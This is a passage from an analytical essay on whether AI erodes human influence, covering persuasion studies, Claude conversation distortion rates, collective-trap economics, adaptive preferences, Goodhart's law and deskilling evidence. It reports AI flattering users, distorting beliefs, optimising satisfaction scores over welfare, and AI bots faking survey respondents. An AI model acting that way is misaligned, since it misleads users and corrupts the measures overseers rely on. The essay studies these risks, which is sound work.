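These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm or good, but nobody knows what many would do. Ten conversations might shift someone's views by 19 points if the lasting effects added up, or by only about 2 if each conversation just renewed the effect of the one before.

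The experiments clearly meet the condition of a shared direction. Everyone who discussed an issue heard arguments for the same side, and AI outperformed human persuaders by more among people who had started out more opposed, though these people also had more room to move. But people chose which side the AI argued for. The results therefore show that whoever instructs the system can gain influence over others, which is closer to rule by a few than to rule by nobody. They do not show whether participants would have endorsed their new opinions after learning that an AI system had argued for an assigned position, possibly with false claims.

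Evidence about AI systems' own leanings is more relevant to a loss of human influence. Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models that nobody had told to persuade them. The models favoured the Democratic nominee, and that candidate's lead among the voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. No campaign had ordered this shared shift. The study used old models, though, and measured voters' choices soon after the conversation.

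AI can also move people towards the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% among people who held it, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. People who became better informed would presumably endorse the change. But the same methods can also mislead people. Costello and colleagues (2026) reported that language models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

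### What happens in real conversations

Paid participants in an experiment may behave differently from people who go to a chatbot with their own problems. *Who's in Charge*, from Anthropic and academic co-authors, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values.

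One of its examples is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature against her own values, which distorts her value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position, which distorts her action.

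A transcript seldom reveals someone's deeper values, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion. A Claude model rated this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". Anthropic reports severe potential for distorting beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

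The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then complained that the words weren't theirs. These figures may be too low, because people who regret something often don't come back to tell the chatbot.

The rates for severe potential could also be too high. If the rating model wrongly labelled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases recorded for beliefs. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

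The study's most worrying finding is that conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than others. Approval was below average where users had apparently acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to complain about it, so a satisfaction survey would miss the people the system had misled most thoroughly.

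The results do not suggest that Claude is moving society in one direction. Distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, including elaborate theories about persecution or their own spiritual importance. This resembles the flattering system in the example, which pushes people further apart. Claude's value judgements could more plausibly influence many people in the same way, since it sometimes told users that a partner was "toxic" or that they should leave. If it did so more readily than friends or counsellors would, it could have a similar effect on many relationships, but the study didn't make that comparison.

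### From conversations to a billion people

If a billion people each had one conversation a day, Anthropic's rates would imply that about 770,000 of those daily conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 480,000 to distort value judgements and 170,000 to distort actions.

How many people this affects depends on how the conversations are distributed. The rate for beliefs implies about 280 million conversations a year. If they struck users at random, the chance that a given person had at least one in a year would be

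1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^365 ≈ 24%,

or roughly 240 million people, most of whom had only one. If each affected person had a hundred, they would number 2.8 million, and many could be in serious trouble. Prevention would look different in the two cases, as would the effect on a society's politics. Some concentration seems likely, because severe potential was more common among users who were vulnerable or emotionally attached to Claude. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't give the number of people.

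Claude's rates also may not apply to a billion users of other systems, because around 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the risk was lowest. A chatbot that people used mainly for companionship could have much higher rates. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect changes in who gave ratings and what they discussed.

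### Changes in wants

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a person's beliefs or wants have changed. Someone who stops supporting the protection of a forest may have learned something about its trees or come to care less about forests. To distinguish the two, researchers could randomly assign people to use different AI assistants for several months. Before and after, they could ask everyone to make trade-offs in which all the facts are given, such as how much income they would give up for free time or a protected forest. If users of one assistant came to make different trade-offs from users of another, different beliefs about the facts could not explain it.

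The closest available measure is a test of what assistants say. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that might support human agency, using 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour. AI wrote the messages, and another model graded the replies. In the test of value manipulation, the user holds an odd value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the user's value and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit.

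The average score was 42%. Meta's models scored 56% and Anthropic's scored 25%, the lowest of any developer. But Anthropic's models scored highest overall across the six behaviours. For example, they scored highest on leaving important decisions to the user, with 60% compared with 18% for xAI's.

Low scores on value manipulation suggest that AI may push people in a common direction, since people with different eccentricities would all hear reasons to want what most people want. But the imaginary users can't change their minds, so the test doesn't measure whether real users would, or for how long. A good friend might also question a decision based on palindromes, so doing so may not be manipulation. People also disagree about what supports agency. Among 468 human raters, agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The grading model's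 agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58.

Scores can change quickly. On a test of whether assistants refuse to act as a user's partner or close friend, one Claude 3.5 model scored 94% and a Claude 4 model scored 13%. All 25 models tested have since been superseded, so the results are better evidence that developers can change this behaviour than of how current assistants behave.

### People who feel more capable

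For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users most often reported being better able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore credited AI with helping her speak better at work and earn more. An American business owner said it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. She felt it was bringing out a version of herself that she wanted to be, so she clearly endorsed this change in her wants or character.

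These accounts are evidence against assuming that heavy use means lost agency. They are weak evidence of how common the gains are, because the sample left out people who tried AI and gave up, and four of the nine authors work for Google or its Jigsaw unit. The authors also warn that feeling more capable may not bring material or lasting gains. Users with the least stable lives reported the largest gains, while Anthropic's study found more potential for distortion among vulnerable users. Both findings could be right, because advice, whether good or bad, affects vulnerable people the most.

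The interviews also suggest that people can gain influence over their own lives without gaining any over society. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in getting tasks done, thinking or managing their emotions. A German actor who used AI every day said she felt powerless to stop what it would do to society.

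## Judging whether a society is going where its members would choose

Most of the daily AI users Beacock and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI would be good for society, yet had no plans to use it less. Someone who knew only that the German actor used AI every day might mistake her use for approval of where it was taking society.

Fit means that what happens is what people would choose. Four kinds of evidence help to judge it: what people buy and do, what they say in surveys, what they endorse after learning more and thinking it over, and how well their lives are going. These often conflict. When King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April 2026, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, yet 43% expected to use AI in future and only 26% did not. These answers can be consistent, because people can decide only whether they use AI themselves,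 not whether everyone else does.

### Paying to keep an app and paying to be rid of it

Economists usually treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer is better off with the product. They take other people's behaviour as given, so they can miss a collective trap, in which that behaviour causes the harm. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for such a trap among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

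Students first chose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks for various sums of money, while everyone else carried on as before. They then made the same choice assuming the researchers had also offered to pay the other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, each student chose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students deactivate, themselves included. In this last step, they could ask for money or give some up.

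To encourage honest answers, a computer set the payment on offer. Students who had said they would accept less than this could receive it, and those who had asked for more could not. Exaggerating could therefore only cost a student a payment she would have been glad to take. These were the average results:

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
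| Payment needed to quit when others are also offered money to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave by herself but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Students who didn't use TikTok disliked it even more, and 83% of them would have paid something for the others to deactivate. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying.

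Ordinary demand data can't reveal this. Let *u*(1) be what the app is worth to someone who uses it, and *u*(0) what it is worth to her to go without it while others use it, with both measured against a world where nobody has it. Her choices reveal only the difference, *u*(1) − *u*(0). For the average TikTok user in the experiment, *u*(1) was −$24 and the difference was $55, so *u*(0) was −$79. Here she is beside an invented app that is simply useful:

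| | Value of using it | Value of going without while others use it | Payment needed to quit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful app | $55 | $0 | $55 |
| TikTok | −$24 | −$79 | $55 |

A company that recorded only downloads, hours of use and willingness to pay would see no difference between the useful app and TikTok. But users are $55 better off with the useful app than in a world without it, and $24 worse off with TikTok than in a world without TikTok.

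The experiment has some weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and people who refuse to deactivate an account probably value it more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Some students may also have chosen deactivation for everyone out of generosity, because the researchers would then pay the other students. Yet in the same experiment with map apps, the average user still wanted to be paid before everyone gave up the apps. Many of these students probably were trapped, though nobody knows how common this is among older people or children.

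The results also depend on how individual answers are combined and which question is asked. The average Instagram user would pay to be rid of it, but only 46% of users would pay anything at all, so a majority might vote to keep it. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, although 60% of the same students had been willing to pay to remove it from their own campus.

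Other markets may also contain traps. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would prefer a world without those brands, and that 91% of iPhone owners would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. No money depended on these answers, so they are weaker evidence.

### Whether AI products are traps

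The main estimate of what AI is worth to consumers uses the measure that hides traps. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for between $1 and $500. On average, users wanted $124.50, but half would have accepted about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July 2026 figure at $183 billion, though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

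This is the equivalent of the $55 for TikTok, except that nobody was paid to quit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out AI's effects on other people. A translator who would demand $500 to give up AI because her competitors all use it adds as much to the total as someone who would demand $500 because he enjoys it.

A study of parents comes closer to testing for a trap. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average amount rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points. It was about $11, or more than 60%, higher in the 80% scenario than in the 20% scenario, as ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) also reports.

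Some of the parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used GPT for learning later scored nearly 20% lower on a test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on reasoning skills, and 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they were willing to pay just as much for their own child's subscription.

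A trap would produce this pattern, in which bad news makes people want a ban but doesn't make them want the product any less. The study does not show how many parents are in such a trap, because they answered a yes-or-no question about the ban and were never asked what they would pay for every child to stop using the product. Only about half of the people who tried to take part understood the payment scheme well enough to continue.

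General opinion polls can't settle the question either. A YouGov poll found that 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, rising to 55% of those aged 18 to 24, according to TechRadar's *It's not just you*. But some of these people may never use it, in which case they aren't trapped into using a product they dislike. King's College London found in June 2026 that 42% of British adults deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security.

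A university could run a fuller test by asking students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term while their classmates kept using it, and how much they would pay for everyone on their course to give it up. It would then carry out one of the choices at random. An industry would be much harder to test this way, since no researcher can credibly offer to switch off AI at every law firm.

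Even that test would miss harms that people don't know about. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which each person gains by delegating work to AI, but the resulting text gets into the training data of later models and makes them worse. People can't put a price on avoiding a harm they have never heard of, which is one reason to ask them again after they have learned more.

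### What people endorse after thinking it over

A deliberative poll measures what a population would think about an issue if its members had better information and time to discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample, give the participants briefing material that advocates on different sides have checked, and put them in small groups with a moderator. The groups question experts with opposing views, and then everyone retakes the survey. A control group takes both surveys without the discussion, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of events in the news.

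In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion. Beforehand, 79% of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40% did. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive proposals, such as a large rise in the federal minimum wage. If voters in general would change their views in similar ways after discussion, ordinary polls had been a poor guide to what Americans would endorse on reflection.

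A sample of 523 is large enough to estimate a percentage to within about four points, but random sampling doesn't correct for biased briefing material or participants' wish to be agreeable. Organisers can test for these problems by running several events with different briefings and moderators. If 40% support a proposal after one event and 70% after another, the results depend more on how the event was run than on what the public thinks.

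Deliberation about AI has mostly covered how it should behave. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held discussions with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterward, majorities in all four countries found it acceptable for chatbots to use a user's past conversations and to seem human, provided that users were told. These results can help a company design a chatbot, but they are little evidence of whether people endorse the spread of chatbots. Meta chose the topic, and choosing the topic can affect measured opinion as easily as it can affect a vote.

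Other dialogues reach many people but give them less chance to reflect. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with those Anthropic's staff had already written, which shows a difference between the company and the public. But the exercise was closer to a good survey than to a deliberative poll, because participants had no briefing and did not talk to each other.

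### What well-being statistics can detect

Another approach is to look at how people's lives are going instead of what they choose. GDP is a poor measure of this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that GDP omits unpaid care and clean air, and that accidents can raise it because people spend money on repairs.

The Lab's alternative, GDP-B, adds the benefit that consumers get from goods beyond what they pay. This works well for free products such as online encyclopedias, which GDP barely captures. But it relies on the payment each person would accept to give up a product while everyone else keeps it. Applied to the students in the experiment, it would record TikTok as a gain of $55 per user every four weeks, even though the students would have paid to abolish it. A "beyond GDP" measure built this way can miss a trap entirely, as GDP does.

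Surveys of well-being don't have that problem, because they don't depend on choices. The World Happiness Report relies on a question in which people imagine a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say where they stand. In the 2024 edition, the United States ranked 10th in the world for people aged 60 and over but 62nd for those under 30. These surveys can detect large differences that a national average would hide, but they don't identify the cause.

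They are much worse at detecting small changes. In a 2020 study, Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found that well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, even though the users had needed payment to leave. If answers on the ladder have a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.18 points. A survey that interviews 1,000 people a year has a standard error of

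2 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.09

for the change between two years, and it takes about twice that to stand out from chance. An effect as big as Facebook's would barely show up if it reached everybody. If it reached a third of the population, the average would move by 0.06 points and nobody would notice. Larger samples would help, and so would following the same people for years, but another cause could easily produce a change of that size.

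High well-being also doesn't guarantee that a society is going where its members would choose. The residents whose AI manager ignores them might all rate their lives 8 out of 10. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. People inside would report being very satisfied, but anyone who would refuse to plug in, as Nozick expected some people would, cares about more than how their life feels.

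### Wants that fit the situation

People's answers on the ladder depend on what they think a good life could be. If their expectations fall, their satisfaction can rise without any improvement in their lives. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to match what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox's change of mind, which happens without his awareness, from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

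The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows there were badly deprived, and Sen thought they had learned to regard their condition as normal. They might also have been unwilling to complain to a stranger. Either way, their answers didn't show how badly off they were.

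The idea is easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes what other people want can claim that those people have adapted to oppression. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that people who seem to accept deprivation are often sensibly giving up one good thing to protect another. A fairer test of whether people have adapted is to give them more options and see whether they choose something they had said they didn't want.

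AI makes that test less reliable. Elster's fox has too few options, but someone with an AI companion may have more options than before and still come to want something different because the companion has influenced her. She would turn down the old option if offered it again, so the test would not reveal that influence.

### Judging by earlier, later or informed wants

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. They write a person's rating of an event as *R*_θ(*s*), where *s* is what happens and θ is what the person wants. The usual methods for training AI treat θ as fixed, but in the paper's model the system's actions can affect both *s* and θ.

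Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support and a smaller share used them for companionship. Suppose one of these users, Nadia, is deciding how to spend her evenings for the next five years. At first, she rates a year of evenings with friends at 8 and a year with an AI companion at 3. After a year with the companion, she would rate friends at 4 and the companion at 10. If she spent the evenings with friends instead, her ratings would not change.

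| Whose wants count | Five years with friends | Five years with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| The ones she starts with | 8 × 5 = 40 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| The ones she ends up with | 8 × 5 = 40 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| The ones she has each year | 8 × 5 = 40 | 3 + (10 × 4) = 43 |

The companion is a disaster by the standard of her earlier wants, but an improvement by the standard of the wants she ends up with or those she has at the time. An AI system that tried to satisfy her later wants would therefore have a reason to change her into someone easier to please. So would one that tried to satisfy the wants she has each year, although the first year would go badly.

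Judging by what people wanted earlier removes that incentive, but it also leaves no room for growth. Few people would like their lives at forty judged by what they wanted at fifteen. The same goes for societies. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and hardly anyone now thinks that the changes since then should count as a loss of fit because they went against that view.

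Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for the system and found that each either encouraged influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be useful. One very cautious objective lets the system act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of wants they might come to have. It would rule out Nadia's companion, because her earlier self objects, and it might also rule out a piano teacher whose pupil hates scales for the first year. The researchers concluded that there may be no straightforward solution, but they based this on the objectives they examined and didn't prove that none exists.

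Informed wants seem to be the best standard of the three, though they don't always give an answer. Suppose that before Nadia starts using the companion, she learns how it works, that it will probably halve her interest in her friends, and that its maker earns more the longer she talks to it. She also meets people who have used it for years, including some who gave it up. If she still wants it, and still approves five years later after a few months without it, it is hard to see what more anyone could ask. This is reflective endorsement, which means approval that lasts once a person has good information, time to think, and knowledge of how their wants were formed.

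If Nadia is informed and objects beforehand but approves afterwards, more facts may not resolve the conflict between her two views. One could give priority to her earlier view on the grounds that the companion's maker had no right to change her without permission. That is a judgement about consent that measurement can't settle, though it can show how often people's earlier and later views conflict. If nearly everyone who took up AI companions had objected beforehand and approved afterwards, their satisfaction would be poor evidence that society was going where its members would choose.

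### Recording what people value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and many co-authors, proposes dealing with some of this by recording people's values in more detail. It argues that a ranking of options doesn't separate lasting values from passing impulses, and that a slogan such as "be helpful" is too vague to apply to new cases. It calls for "thick" models of value, which would record such things as why a person makes a choice and which relationships and social norms that choice depends on.

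A ranking of how Nadia prefers to spend her evenings would show only that she used to put friends first and now puts the companion first. A fuller record might also include that she wants to be someone her friends can rely on in a bad month. She could then judge her new evenings by that value, and she might find that the companion had made her a better listener or that she had stopped returning her friends' calls.

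Some of the same researchers tested a related method in 2024. A chatbot interviewed about 500 Americans on what someone should attend to in a difficult situation, such as advising a girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share considered the result fair even if their own value had not ranked highest.

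This is impressive for such divisive subjects, but it shows only that people liked the process, and the map could still be inaccurate. The method may also suffer from the problem it is meant to solve, because the interviewer was an AI system and could have influenced the values it recorded. Researchers could check for this by having several AI systems and some human interviewers question similar groups, then comparing the maps.

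### Measures that stop working when people use them

Even if a government found a good measure of fit, telling every agency to raise it could make the measure unreliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people usually state it as "a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target."

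Suppose an AI adviser has ten units of effort to spend on each user. Each unit of real help raises the user's satisfaction score by 1 and her welfare by 1. Each unit of flattery raises the score by 2 but lowers her welfare by 1.

| Units of help | Units of flattery | Satisfaction score | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

As long as nobody is trying to raise the score, advisers probably differ mainly in how much they help, and the score is a decent guide to welfare. Once the developer trains the system to maximise the score, the result is the bottom row, where satisfaction has doubled but users are worse off than with no advice. People gave thumbs-up ratings to distorting conversations with Claude, which suggests that this is plausible.

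Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) how this could happen to a whole society. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that can be measured quickly, so institutions would improve fastest at those. Police forces might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and companies might raise reported life satisfaction without helping people live well. People would notice some problems and add new measures, which AI systems would also learn to satisfy. In his account, there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

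Christiano offered little evidence for how likely this scenario is. Societies have long spotted bad targets. When Soviet factories met their quotas with useless goods, hardly anyone who had to use the goods was fooled. People can still see for themselves whether their street is safe. The scenario is more convincing for things people can't observe directly, such as the solvency of a pension fund or the long-term effect of a school, and for institutions that change faster than anyone can check them.

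### Surveys without people

Most of the standards in this section ultimately rely on asking people questions, so they, like election polls, are vulnerable to AI programs that pose as respondents. In Sean Westwood's 2025 experiment, an AI respondent passed nearly all the usual checks for bots, at a cost of about five cents per completed survey. It maintained a consistent persona, kept track of its earlier answers and wrote in a style suited to its supposed education. It gave plausible answers to questions about economic trade-offs, and could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it.

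The studies of parents and of AI's value to consumers both recruited people through Prolific, an online platform. There is no sign that bots distorted either study, but a small number could. If 5% of the respondents in the study of AI's value had been programs that refused every offer up to $500, they would have raised the average from about $105 to $124.50, and the national total by about $27 billion a year. Someone who wanted AI to look popular could do this cheaply, and so could someone who only wanted the survey fee, if their program happened to refuse the offers.

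One defence is to recruit a panel whose members have proved who they are. Another is to check online surveys against ones done in person or by post, as with polls on policy. If 42% of online respondents want to abolish generative AI and 55% of those interviewed in person do, at least one of the samples may be unrepresentative, though people also answer differently when facing an interviewer.

Asking for evidence of behaviour as well as stated opinions also helps. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that the researchers would visit their profiles and require screenshots of their app usage, which are harder to fake than a ticked box. In-person deliberative polls are safer still, because a program can't pose as someone in the room, but many organisers have moved them online to save money. Some now use automated moderators, which brings back the risk that AI will influence the opinions it helps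 collect.

A government could guard against Goodhart's law by keeping some measures out of anyone's targets. It might reward agencies for one set of results and have an independent statistical office check another set, chosen at random each year and announced only afterwards. In the invented example, an auditor who interviewed 50 users in depth would soon find that their lives were getting worse while the score went up. These checks work only if the auditor's findings don't become next year's training data and an agency that does badly can't cut the auditor's budget.

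## Testing whether people could still change course

Discovering in an audit that people's lives are getting worse helps only if someone can still act on it. Surveys, votes and override rates record what people want and do now, but they are poor evidence of what people could do instead. The ability to change course therefore needs its own test.

In a hypothetical benefits agency, staff approve every AI recommendation, claimants are satisfied, and the director is allowed to switch the system off at any time. After a scandal, she decides to do so, but finds that the agency has only a quarter of the caseworkers it would need, that most of them have never assessed a claim by hand, and that only the supplier's software can read the records. The agency would have done well on most measures of influence and fit until she tried to switch the system off.

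To change course, an agency head would need people who can do the work without AI, someone who knows how the AI system works, legal authority to stop it, and enough money and time. If other agencies relied on the same system, she would also need a way to coordinate with them. Lacking any one of these could stop her. An agency with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five such requirements would meet all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

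### Skill without AI

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The clinics then used the AI on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

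The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

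The two periods differed in other ways, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they looked. The five women among the doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

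Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. If AI had simply taken over a skill they were losing, one would expect detection to return to at least the earlier 28.4%. Either something else lowered detection in the later period, or AI made the doctors less attentive even while it was on. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published criticism and adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

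A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterward, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first.

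Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since AI had not improved their results. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. That gap is serious because people could recover from a month-long loss of skill, but a permanent loss could make a decision to use AI irreversible.

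People may first lose the skills they would need most when taking back control. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

### People who never learn

Someone who has lost a skill can practise again, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes as a simple remedy in principle. This remedy is less help to people who never had the skill.

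Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let about half use GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap was smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

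In that experiment, most AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. However, participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the problems, which nobody earned more for solving. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Participants asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed.

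Professionals may be affected too. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, against 67% for the rest, and did especially badly at diagnosing errors. The article also mentions accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

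The experiments were too short to show what years of use would do. An organisation could also lose a skill through staff turnover, without anyone forgetting it. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers can all assess claims by hand, and 10% of them leave each year. If their replacements learn to work only with AI, about 590 people will still have the skill after five years (1,000 × 0.9⁵), 349 after ten and 122 after twenty. A study that followed the same caseworkers over time would find no deskilling.

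### What outages reveal

Societies rarely switch off something they depend on to see what happens, but sometimes it fails by accident. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world for nearly 24 hours. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved, but the outage still tested how organisations cope without software they use all day.

Social services offices in Orange County, California, went back to paper during a Microsoft 365 outage, according to New University's *Microsoft 365 outage halted social services in Orange County* (2026). They received roughly 2,000 applications that day, but staff could not check whether people were eligible or what benefits they already had. Workers on family violence cases could not open their client databases. In Japan, some companies seem to have returned to fax machines, as Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning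 after an outage took down Outlook* reports. British police forces that could not receive online crime reports asked people to phone about urgent matters, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

These fallbacks were older methods that people still remembered and had the equipment for. They worked for taking applications and passing on messages, but much less well for deciding what someone was entitled to. An agency that used AI for those decisions would have even less to fall back on. Switching to another company's AI might not have helped either. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also had trouble with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft's.

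The outage also showed that even a system's owners may know little about it. In a preliminary report summarised in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*, Microsoft attributed the outage to a combination of a traffic surge, reduced server capacity and a bug it had introduced in July. The bug had passed the usual tests and gone unnoticed for months. During the recovery, servers stopped responding again when traffic returned. The next day, a routine router replacement at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide halt to American flights in 25 years, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Engineers can't always foresee the effects of replacing a router, so they may badly misjudge the effects of removing an AI system from hundreds of procedures.

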